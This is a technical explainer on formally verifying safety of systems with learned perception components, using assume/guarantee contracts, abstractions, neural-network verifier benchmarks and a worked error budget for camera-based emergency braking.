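# Contracts and abstractions for machine-learning components that have no formal model

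## Formal models, contracts and abstractions

Many cars, aircraft and robots contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. Learned components make it hard to show that the whole machine is safe, because a mathematical proof of safety needs a formal model of every part, meaning a description exact enough for a person or a software tool to derive properties from it. Engineers can write such a model for a car's motion or for the program that operates its brakes, but usually not for the neural network. They can often supply a contract instead, which states what the component must deliver and under which conditions, or an abstraction, which is a simpler stand-in that covers everything the component can do.

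### The closed loop

Both ideas depend on how the component is connected to the rest of the system. In a car that keeps itself in its lane, the car and the physics of its motion form the plant, whose state is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. A camera, the sensor, turns the state and the surroundings into an image. A neural network turns the image into an estimate, for instance of the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The sensor and the network together form the perception component. The controller computes a steering command from the estimate, the command moves the car, and the camera records another image from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because each action changes the next measurement.

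In the notation of Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, one turn of the loop is a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, and e is the environment, including light, rain, fog and the road surface. The perception component h takes the state and the environment and produces an estimate. The controller g turns the estimate into a command. The plant dynamics f give the new state from the old state and the command.

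Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, model the sensor and the network as two separate functions applied in sequence. They also give a good reason for treating the two together in a proof. Nobody knows exactly how every environmental factor shapes an image, so they see no point in trying to prove anything mathematical about the sensor function alone.

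Engineers know some of the components in the equation much better than others. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the plant and the controller are typically available as formulas or code, while the perception component is a black box, so an engineer can do little more than feed it inputs and record its outputs. In the paper's example, a system that lands an aircraft by camera, the perception software is well beyond what existing tools for verifying neural networks can handle.

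### Safety proofs and invariants

A run of the system, also called an execution or trace, is the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), ... that the equation generates. To define safety, the designer specifies three sets: the unsafe states, such as every state in which the car is over the lane boundary; the permitted starting states; and the operating conditions, which are the environments the system is designed for (industry calls these the operational design domain). The system is safe if no run that begins in a permitted starting state, in any environment within the operating conditions, reaches an unsafe state.

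Simulation cannot prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state, because there are infinitely many possible runs and each may go on indefinitely. One way to prove it is to find an invariant, a set R of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Suppose R contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and every step from a state in R leads to a state in R. Then the system starts in R and stays there after every step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof requires checking single steps from the states in R instead of whole runs.

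In a toy example of lane keeping, the state x is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and any offset beyond 1.5 metres is unsafe. At each step the controller moves the car back by half of the estimated offset. If the estimate is perfect, each step halves the offset. The set R of offsets up to 1 metre on either side is then an invariant, because halving an offset in R gives another offset in R.

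Designers commonly start by assuming perfect perception. Miao and colleagues explicitly assume that, with an ideal perception component and a suitable controller, every step from the set R leads back into R. Techniques for finding such sets are well developed. The argument fails for a learned perception component h, because the step then depends on h, and nobody can write h down in a form that a proof could use.

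### Contracts

A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is a statement about a component's inputs and surroundings, and the guarantee G is a statement about its outputs. Following Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, a run satisfies the contract when A implies G on that run. The component satisfies the contract when all of its runs do. (Some contracts hold only with a stated probability, and combining those takes additional rules.)

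Because a contract says that the assumption implies the guarantee, a component satisfies it on any run where the assumption is false, whatever the component does. If the contract of a distance estimator assumes dry weather, the estimator satisfies it in heavy rain even when its output is nonsense. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, illustrates this with a Paris courier service. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must then deliver it within four hours. For a heavier parcel, the courier has no obligation. Meyer concludes that the caller is at fault if it calls a routine without meeting the precondition, and the routine is at fault if it breaks its postcondition. This rule applies only partly to machines, since the "caller" of a camera includes the weather, and an assumption about fog is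 useful only if somebody can find out whether there is fog.

Meyer popularised design by contract for software, building on the logic of Floyd and Hoare, in which a piece of a program has a precondition and a postcondition. Researchers later extended the idea to systems with physical parts. Assumptions and guarantees for these systems have to describe quantities that change continuously over time, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) explains. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brought the competing versions under one general theory, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed contracts for systems that contain neural networks.

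### Refinement, and a braking system in three parts

One contract refines another when it is at least as strong and can replace it. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, describe the refining contract as one that assumes less and guarantees more wherever the original assumption holds. Suppose a braking system needs distances accurate to 2 metres in dry weather. A sensor whose contract guarantees accuracy to 1 metre in both dry weather and rain refines that requirement, so the engineer can install it without changing the rest of the safety argument. A sensor whose contract guarantees accuracy to half a metre, but only in dry weather and daylight, does not refine it, because the requirement also covers dry nights.

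Sharf and colleagues prove that any component satisfying a contract that refines another also satisfies the original contract, and that refinement is transitive. A designer can therefore split a contract for the whole machine into contracts for subsystems, and split those again for individual parts.

Vin and colleagues use automatic emergency braking as their running example. They divide it into a perception system (which estimates distance), a control system and an actuator. The table below uses the same division, but with simpler contracts and illustrative round numbers. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at no more than 20 metres per second.

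| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimator | Dry weather; a vehicle ahead | A new estimate every 0.1 seconds, within 2 metres of the true distance |
| Controller | An estimate arrives every 0.1 seconds | Full braking as soon as an estimate is 29 metres or less, held until the car stops |
| Brakes | Dry road; command for full braking | Speed falls by at least 8 metres per second, every second, until the car stops |

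The claim about the whole system is that the car does not hit the vehicle if the weather is dry and the first estimate arrives while the gap is more than 31 metres. The derivation starts from the last estimate above 29 metres. The estimator guarantees that the true distance at that moment is more than 27 metres. The car covers at most 2 metres before the next estimate, which leaves more than 25. That estimate is 29 metres or less, so the controller's guarantee means that full braking begins. The guarantee on the brakes means that a car at 20 metres per second then needs at most 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it stops before reaching the vehicle.

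The derivation uses only the figure of 2 metres and the conditions under which it holds, and nothing about the inside of the neural network. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the engineer has to recheck the estimator's contract, but the reasoning about the controller and the brakes still holds. *ScenicProver* gives this as a main reason for working part by part, since a change anywhere invalidates earlier tests of the whole system. Size is another reason, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a faithful single model of a complete system with learned parts as generally intractable.

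The derivation also exposes a hidden assumption, that the brakes act the instant the command arrives. If they need 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 4 metres and the threshold has to rise to 33 metres. Benveniste and colleagues count exposing such assumptions among the chief benefits of contracts, especially when different companies build the parts. Similar trouble can arise when designers interpret the numbers passed between parts differently. If the estimator measures distance from the windscreen but the controller's designer assumed it was measured from the front bumper, the car may crash even though each part satisfies its contract.

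The last step is to prove that the three contracts combined refine the contract for the whole. This can be hard even when every part is simple. Vin and colleagues combined the contracts for their braking system automatically, but they wrote the proof of the final refinement by hand in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, because it involved a kind of arithmetic that has no general decision procedure.

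In the simplest case that Păsăreanu and colleagues describe, one part has the desired property whenever an assumption holds, and the rest of the system guarantees the assumption, so the whole system has the property. A closed loop is more complicated because the dependence can run both ways. Hard braking tilts the car and its camera, so the accuracy of the estimate may depend on the braking, which depends on the estimate. Rules exist for such circular cases, and they are sound because the argument proceeds step by step in time, much like the argument for an invariant.

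### Abstraction and conformance

A contract is a pair of statements, while an abstraction is something an engineer can substitute for the component in the equation. For perception, the abstraction is commonly a function M that maps each state x to a set M(x) of possible estimates, where the real component produces just one. With M in the loop, the next state is no longer unique, so the proof has to cover every estimate in M(x) at every step.

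The real component conforms to M when its estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every relevant state x and every environment e within the operating conditions. Conformance can also be read as satisfying a contract whose assumption is the range of states and environments and whose guarantee is that the estimate lies in M(x). Miao and colleagues pair conformance with a second condition, called correctness, which requires that from any state x in the invariant R, every estimate in M(x) leads to a command that keeps the system in R.

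The two conditions together prove the real system safe. When the real system is in R, its estimate is in M(x) by conformance, and every estimate in M(x) leads back into R by correctness. The system is therefore in R at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. Hsieh and colleagues state the general principle that the stand-in system's runs include all the real system's runs, so any invariant of the stand-in is also an invariant of the real system. The proof allows the environment to change between steps, as when a car drives out of a tunnel into sunlight, as long as the environment stays within the operating conditions.

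Conformance need only hold in states that the system can reach. Li and colleagues argue that the proof can start from a very crude overestimate of these states and establish a much tighter one. This avoids the apparent circularity of needing the proof to find the reachable states.

In the toy example, let M(x) contain every estimate within 1 metre of the true offset x. The estimate is then x + w, where the error w is at most 1 metre in either direction, and the new offset is x − (x + w)/2 = (x − w)/2. Since x and w are both at most 1 metre in size, the new offset is too. R is therefore still an invariant, and any network whose error never exceeds 1 metre keeps the car in its lane.

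Hsieh and colleagues point out two useless extremes for the size of M(x). If M(x) contains only the network's actual output, conformance is trivial but the proof is as hard as before. If M(x) contains every conceivable estimate, conformance is again trivial but the proof fails. Less extreme choices can also fail. Suppose M allows errors of up to 2 metres for a network that never errs by more than half a metre. The stand-in car can drift from the centre to 1 metre, then 1.5, then 1.75, which is unsafe. The proof then fails, even though the real car would never do this.

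The more dangerous failure is an M that is too small. Suppose the engineer has proved the toy car safe for errors of up to 1 metre, but a low sun makes the network's estimate wrong by 1.6 metres, always to the same side. Starting from the exact centre of the lane, the car's offset grows to 0.8 metres, then 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, exceeding the limit at the fifth step. The proof is still correct for the stand-in, but the real component no longer conforms to the stand-in. Li and colleagues found that a sun near the horizon is one of the conditions that can make their landing system unsafe.

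A lapse in conformance does not always cause an accident. If the toy network makes the 1.6-metre error once, with the car at the centre, the offset rises to 0.8 metres and then stays within R as long as the later errors are within bounds. Hsieh and colleagues see this as an advantage of analysing the whole system over time, because a physical machine moves smoothly enough to tolerate an occasional wrong estimate. However, the proof covers only runs without lapses, so it cannot distinguish a harmless lapse from one that causes an accident.

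How far a proof of this kind can be trusted therefore depends on the evidence for conformance, which is empirical for real perception. Li and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real perception component will conform perfectly. Miao and colleagues used data to learn which true states could lie behind each estimate, then had the controller act on the riskiest of those states. In simulation, this restored safety in 33 of 45 driving scenarios in which a camera-based cruise control had behaved unsafely. They attribute the 12 failures to places where the learned sets of states did not fully conform.

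## Which models engineers have, and why the formal one is missing

A team that wants to write a contract for a distance estimator, or to build a stand-in for it, already has requirements, diagrams, code, recordings and a trained network. Engineers may call any of these a model, but these artifacts contribute very different things to a proof, as the table shows for the automatic braking system from the previous section.

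| Artefact | What a proof can use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in natural language | The goal, once somebody turns "must not hit the vehicle ahead" into a set of unsafe states | Exact meanings for words such as "vehicle", and the conditions the writer took for granted |
| Block diagram of car and controller | The plant dynamics f and the controller g, with time steps and limits | The perception component, for which the diagram often has only a placeholder |
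| Simulator | Runs that end in a crash, since one such run refutes a claim of safety in the simulated world | Conclusions about runs that nobody simulated; evidence that rendered images match camera images |
| Controller code | The exact command that follows from each estimate | Any link between the estimate and the true distance |
| Supplier data sheet | Frame rate, delay and temperature range, if the supplier means them as worst cases | The largest possible error, where the sheet gives only a typical one |
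| Recorded data | Counterexamples to a claimed error bound; estimates of how often errors occur | A bound for images that nobody recorded |
| Trained weights | The exact function from image to estimate | The images that the camera can deliver in a given state |

The placeholder in the block diagram can mislead, because it is a guess about the neural network, yet a proof that includes it looks complete. If the placeholder passes on the true distance, the team has proved the car safe only for perfect perception. If it adds normally distributed noise, the error is unbounded, and a worst-case proof cannot succeed until somebody picks a bound.

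Recorded data gives evidence about the network, but less than its volume suggests. Suppose the team has 300,000 images with measured distances, and the estimator is never wrong by more than 2 metres on any of them. If the images were independent samples of future driving, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that a larger error occurs in fewer than about 1 image in 100,000. At ten images a second, that still allows one such error every 2.8 hours. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners, one of whom gave at most one collision in a billion hours as an example of a top-level requirement. A single large error need not cause a collision, but the two rates are too far apart for recordings alone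 to show that such a requirement is met.

Simulators help least with dangerous, unusual situations, which is where the team needs them most. The interviewees reported that engineers can rarely collect enough real data on these situations to simulate them realistically, because collecting it would be dangerous.

### Three separate gaps

Engineers who say they have no formal model of a perception component may mean that they have no specification of which outputs are correct. They may mean that they have no model of the sensor and the surroundings, so nobody can tell which images may arise in which state. Or they may mean that no analysis tool finishes on a network of that size. These problems have different remedies, and a faster tool helps only with the last.

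ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has none of these problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 such networks, each with 300 neurons. The five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the five outputs determine the turn advisory. An engineer can therefore write a property in terms of the physical situation, and current tools can check it.

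The distance estimator has a clear specification, since its output must lie within 2 metres of the true distance. But without a sensor model, nothing defines which images a vehicle 25 metres away could produce, so there is no set of images to check. A pedestrian detector has a more basic problem, because no formula determines whether its answer is right even for a single image.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, listed six factors that limit the safe use of learned components:

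1. The environment is open and changes.
2. Data takes over the role of the specification, so somebody has to collect, clean, label and manage it systematically.
3. Training and data introduce uncertainty about whether a prediction is valid.
4. Classical verification methods do not scale to large, highly nonlinear networks.
5. Safety specifications for the learned component can be hard to derive.
6. Engineers keep revising the component, and they also have to guard it against hardware faults.

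Only the fourth factor is mainly computational. The others would remain even if a verifier could check a network of any size in a second.

### Defining a pedestrian

A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers. A formal specification of a pedestrian detector would have to divide all such lists into those that show a pedestrian and those that do not. Nobody knows how to write that specification, and it would be just as hard to write if a programmer had coded the detector by hand.

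Development teams use labelled examples instead. These cover a finite number of images and depend on human judgement, which is not always consistent. One engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed said annotators had to mark whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane, but could not agree on what that meant while the car was changing lanes. Another doubted whether anyone could define sufficient coverage for child pedestrians: "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?"

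Bensalem and colleagues consider object detection relatively straightforward to specify, because a designer can set a limit on the error rate. They see more difficulty in control tasks, where somebody has to translate the safety requirement into a reward signal for training. An error rate is enough for a statistical claim about the detector, but not to show that a car stops, because the same rate can describe very different behaviour. A detector that misses each pedestrian in 1 frame out of 100, at scattered moments, causes a delay of a tenth of a second, but if it misses the same 1 pedestrian out of 100 in every frame, the car never brakes for that person.

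A designer can avoid defining pedestrians in pixels by writing the specification in terms of the street. For example, whenever a person stands in the car's path less than 30 metres ahead, the component must report an obstacle. The braking contract in the previous section also referred to a physical object when it assumed "a vehicle ahead". This version is precise enough to use in a safety argument. To prove that the component meets it, though, the designer needs a sensor model that covers every image a person standing there could produce, and that model is missing.

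### The open environment

Engineers can model a lens and an image chip fairly well, but they cannot list everything that may appear in front of the camera. An image depends on clothing, wet asphalt, dirt on the glass and the angle of the sun. Some factors are easy to name and still have large effects. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet, a perception system for aircraft taxiing, performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Factors nobody has thought of are harder to handle because they appear in neither the test plan nor the model.

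Verification engineers traditionally handle an unknown environment by allowing it to do anything within stated limits. This works for a device driver, which interacts with its surroundings through a few well-defined signals. In traffic, this approach usually allows too much. If other motorists may do anything physically possible, one of them can always cause a crash, and the proof fails for every design. The designer therefore has to exclude some behaviour, and every exclusion becomes an assumption that may be false on the road.

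In industry, engineers record many of these exclusions in the operational design domain. Habibullah and colleagues found that 63% of their participants brought it up. The participants' difficulties included detecting when the car has left the domain and collecting data for all of it (images of animals, for instance, are hard to find). One participant expected cars to end up in situations that no one could predict. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) argued that verification should cover all circumstances, not only expected inputs, since a broken sensor may send unexpected data to a model inside a larger system.

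### Suppliers, retraining and unwritten assumptions

The information needed for a proof is often spread across several companies. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 experts between March and June 2025, from companies that included a car manufacturer, suppliers of safety-critical software, and firms that sell annotation, perception or data services. In a supply chain like this, the company that must argue that the whole car is safe may receive the perception software as a compiled program with a data sheet, and never see the weights or the training images.

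Even a good model of the component goes out of date. Saeeda and Abraham call it "semantic drift" when the written requirements no longer match what the system does, and they describe a growing backlog of validation work as software updates arrive faster than teams can check them. New hardware has a similar effect. A camera with a different resolution or field of view changes the input to the network, and the team has to recalibrate the software that combines camera data with data from other sensors. If the team postpones this work, the documents no longer describe the current system.

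The effects of a change are also hard to predict from its size. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that a machine-learning system can degrade completely when something in it is only slightly off. Even a minor retraining therefore calls for a new conformance check.

Many of the assumptions are never put in a form that a tool could check. Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Participants in all seven discussed how to break requirements into smaller ones, which they found hardest at the machine-learning component. One said of the classical top-down approach that "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". Another could work out roughly what accuracy a function needed, but not how precise the annotations had to be, because that depended on how the software worked. The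 teams relied on scenarios, simulation and descriptions of the operating conditions, and refined their requirements as they tested.

These methods help engineers discover what a system should do, but they seldom produce a statement such as "rainfall below 0.1 millimetres per hour, road friction above 0.7". A tool could evaluate that condition, but a person has to interpret "dry weather". A clear requirement can also be unrealistic. One participant said that clients sometimes supplied well-written accuracy requirements that were basically impossible to meet with the data they sent.

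Both interview studies drew mainly on the Swedish automotive industry, and neither chose its participants at random. They are good evidence that these problems exist in serious companies, but not of how common the problems are. Neither study measured how often engineers write formal assumptions, although the engineers' reliance on scenarios and prose suggests that they rarely do. An earlier survey of case studies, *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), likewise reported that mathematical proofs of correctness for learned models are rare in practice.

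### The trained weights as a formal model

One could argue that a trained network already has a formal model. It is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and its file defines the output for every input. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) agrees that networks follow a precise sequence of instructions, like ordinary programs, and are in principle open to formal verification, but adds that it may be unclear what correctness means for a network.

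The objection is right about the network and wrong about the perception component. Let N be the network and s the sensor, so that the perception component is h(x, e) = N(s(x, e)). The guarantee on the distance estimator is then

|N(s(x, e)) − d(x)| ≤ 2 for every state x and environment e within the operating conditions,

where d(x) is the true distance in metres. The weights define N completely and contain no definition of s. Without s, a tool has no way to know which images it should check. If it checks all possible images, it will soon find some pattern of random pixels for which the estimate is absurd, and nobody will learn anything about the car.

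Some researchers replace the missing camera model with a second neural network that imitates the camera. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the environment, and produces an image with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form a single network with only five inputs, and verification tools check whether the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

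A similar benchmark uses an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The property requires the controller's output to stay within a stated margin of a simple linear formula, so checking it is a small conformance check in the sense of the previous section. Several tools settled all 60 cases, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in 1.

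These results show that verifiers can handle a camera in the loop when somebody supplies a formula for the camera. However, the results hold only for images the generator can produce. If dirt on a real lens creates an image that no setting of the four numbers reproduces, the proof does not cover it. The team has replaced the question of whether the estimator meets its contract with the question of whether the generator covers the real camera, which it can answer only with data.

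The network in the weights file may also differ from the program that runs in the car. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verification tools assume real numbers, while computers use rounded floating-point numbers. A supplier may compress the network for a cheaper chip, or crop and rescale the images before the network processes them. A proof about the original network may therefore not hold for the program in the car.

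### What verifiers can prove in 2026

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof covers every input in a specified region, while a test checks only one. Given a network f, a set V of inputs and a property ψ of the output, the verifier decides whether ψ(f(v)) holds for all v in V. It searches for a counterexample, an input in V for which the property fails. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

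The most successful tools compute bounds on the output of each neuron, layer by layer, for all inputs in V at once. When the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove the property, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each. Suppose a network takes one input v between −1 and 1 and outputs the sum of two neurons, max(0, v) and max(0, −v). The engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds allow a sum of 2 and the proof fails. If the tool handles v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 separately, one of the neurons is always 0 in each case and the sum is at most 1. The drawback is that the number of cases can double with every neuron that might switch on or off.

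VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, provides the best public evidence of what they can do. Eight teams entered in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still called neural-network verification an open problem, and the 2026 report does too. A tool named α,β-CROWN won both years. In the main track of 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases within the time limits, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

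| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice throughout a range of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | A set of safe states is an invariant | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
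| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small changes to all pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after small changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same class after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same class after small changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

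Whether a proof succeeds depends on the type of network, how its developers trained it and how much the input may change, as well as on the network's size. The tool handled all 18 cases for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the cases open for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The VGG16 results show that the limit on size is less strict, at least for some properties, than Bensalem and colleagues described in 2023. They wrote that robustness verifiers were limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input values that could vary, and they doubted that traditional methods would ever work for modern networks.

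The proportions in the table are not typical success rates, because the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed easy cases. Networks that researchers trained specifically to make proofs easier give a better indication. One correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. A team that wants provable robustness to such changes may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

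The traffic-sign results, however, show that high accuracy on test images does not indicate that a proof will succeed. Two of the three networks recognised over 95% of German test signs, but the tool still found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases.

Verifiers are programs and contain mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner made one error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that an independent program can check. Until then, a team that relies on a result for safety would do well to repeat the verification with another tool.

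### From one image to a car that stops

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image v₀ with correct class c if it assigns c to every image whose pixel values all lie within a small distance ε of those in v₀. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that research concentrates on this property because it is always well defined, while a specification of correct behaviour is impractical or even impossible to write for many learned models. The property's popularity therefore does not mean that a safety proof needs it.

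*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives an example of a safety property whose precondition is that a vehicle is near an obstacle and whose postcondition names the action to avoid. Engineers can write this property for a network whose inputs are distances and speeds, as they do for ACAS Xu. It is harder to write for a network that receives images, because "near an obstacle" is not a simple region of pixel values.

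A proof of local robustness also covers very little of a drive. In the benchmark with indoor object classifiers, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The car in the braking example, at 20 metres per second, travels that far in half a microsecond. It travels 2 metres between two estimates, so an engineer would need 100,000 such proofs end to end to cover the gap, for one path, one obstacle and one lighting condition. Changes in pixel values are no closer to the conditions on a road, since rain or a low sun alters an image by far more than a few brightness levels, and in patterns that a per-pixel limit does not describe.

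A robust component can also be wrong. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes local robustness as an output that does not vary under small changes to the input. An estimator that always returns 50 metres is robust in this sense, but the braking controller would never brake, because it waits for an estimate of 29 metres or less. The definition with a correct class c rules out some of these cases, but only around images that somebody has already labelled.

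A counterexample to robustness also does not show that the car will crash. The braking argument tolerates errors of up to 2 metres, so a disturbance that shifts the estimate from 25.0 to 25.5 metres is harmless, even if it violates a strict robustness property. To judge whether an error is dangerous, the engineer has to know how much error the rest of the system can absorb, which depends on the brakes, the speed and the controller.

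## Deriving the contract from the system's safety requirement

An engineer can work out how much perception error a system can absorb before anyone has trained a network. The calculation starts from the safety requirement for the whole machine and ends with a contract for the perception component:

1. State the system requirement as a set of unsafe states.
2. Assume perfect perception and prove that the controller keeps the system out of those states.
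3. Let the estimate be wrong, and find the largest error for which the proof still works.
4. Write that limit as the component's guarantee.
5. Write the conditions that the component needs in order to stay within the limit as the assumption.

Step 3 needs no model of the camera or the network. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats each output of the perception component as the true value plus an error, so reasoning about safety requires only a bound on that error.

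### An error budget for a braking car

The braking example in the first section assumed an estimator accurate to 2 metres and showed that the car stops in time. This example starts from the stopping requirement and derives the accuracy the estimator needs, again with illustrative numbers. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed v and receives a distance estimate every T = 0.1 seconds. Once an estimate is D = 35 metres or less, the car brakes fully and keeps braking until it stops, decelerating at b = 8 m/s², the figure that *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) also uses for emergency braking. It must stop at least 1 metre short of the obstacle.

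Suppose first that perception is perfect. As in the earlier example, the car travels up to vT metres between the last estimate above the threshold and the next one, so it starts braking with more than D − vT metres left. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, it has more than 33 metres left and needs 25, so it stops more than 8 metres short, which is 7 metres more than the requirement.

Now suppose the estimate can exceed the true distance by up to ε metres. An estimate above 35 metres then shows only that the obstacle is more than 35 − ε metres away, so the car may start braking ε metres later. It still stops at least 1 metre short if

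ε ≤ D − vT − v²/(2b) − 1

| Speed | Travel between estimates | Braking distance | Largest permitted overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 m | 6.25 m | 26.75 m |
| 20 m/s | 2 m | 25 m | 7 m |
| 22 m/s | 2.2 m | 30.25 m | 1.55 m |
| 23 m/s | 2.3 m | 33.06 m | none (−1.36 m) |

The permitted error reaches zero at about 22.5 m/s. At 23 m/s, even a car with perfect perception may have only 32.7 metres left when it starts braking, which is less than its braking distance. Improving the network cannot fix this, so the designer has to change the controller. A threshold of 36.4 metres would be enough for perfect estimates, and 38.4 metres for estimates that can be up to 2 metres too high.

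For a car that drives at up to 20 m/s, the contract could assume a stationary obstacle in the lane, daylight, no rain and a clean lens. It could guarantee that every 0.1 seconds the component reports a distance at most 7 metres above the true one. The braking deceleration of 8 m/s² stays in the contract for the brakes. The car also needs its first estimate while it is at least 26 metres from the obstacle, or it may be too late to stop.

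This guarantee is stronger than the proof requires. At 20 m/s, exactly one estimate arrives while the car is between 28 and 26 metres from the obstacle. If that estimate is at most 35 metres, the car stops in time, however wrong the estimates at 60 metres were. Engineers can therefore concentrate test data on the distances where errors matter.

The limit of 7 metres also covers lower speeds, because the permitted error grows as the car slows down. Designers should check this for each controller, because a slower car is not always safer. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) describes a car that brakes gently when far from an obstacle and hard when close to it, and that detects the obstacle only half the time. Starting 20 metres away, this car is more likely to avoid a collision at 9 m/s than at 8 m/s, because the faster car sooner reaches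 the distance at which it brakes hard.

### Missed detections and needless braking

When a detector misses an obstacle, it usually returns no distance, and the controller carries on as if the road were clear. The miss is in effect an infinite overestimate, which breaks any error bound. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its estimator reads 7 metres too high whenever it detects the obstacle. At 28.1 metres from the obstacle, the estimator reports 35.1 metres and the car does not brake. At 26.1 metres, the estimator misses the obstacle and the car still does not brake. At 24.1 metres, the estimator reports 31.1 metres and the car brakes, but it needs 25 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at nearly 4 m/s.

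The wording of the guarantee therefore matters. A component that never reports anything satisfies "every reported distance is at most 7 metres too high", but not "every 0.1 seconds, the component reports a distance at most 7 metres too high".

An estimator that always reports zero satisfies even the better wording, but then the car never gets anywhere. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) study a very similar car that drives at constant speed along a single-lane road and brakes to a stop when its distance estimate falls below a threshold. They note that false detections might make this car useless but never unsafe. That holds on their road, where the only hazards are stationary objects ahead, but in traffic a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

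The designer therefore needs a second guarantee, for example that the estimate stays above 35 metres whenever the lane is clear for at least 45 metres. An obstacle between 35 and 45 metres away may or may not trigger the brakes, which allows underestimates of up to 10 metres.

The two guarantees conflict. The car receives 36,000 estimates an hour, so one false alarm in a million estimates would stop it about once every 28 hours of driving. The designer could require two consecutive estimates of 35 metres or less before the car brakes. This would prevent isolated false alarms from stopping the car, but it would delay braking by 0.1 seconds, which would reduce the permitted overestimate at 20 m/s from 7 metres to 5. At 22 m/s, the permitted overestimate would become negative, so the car could no longer drive at that speed.

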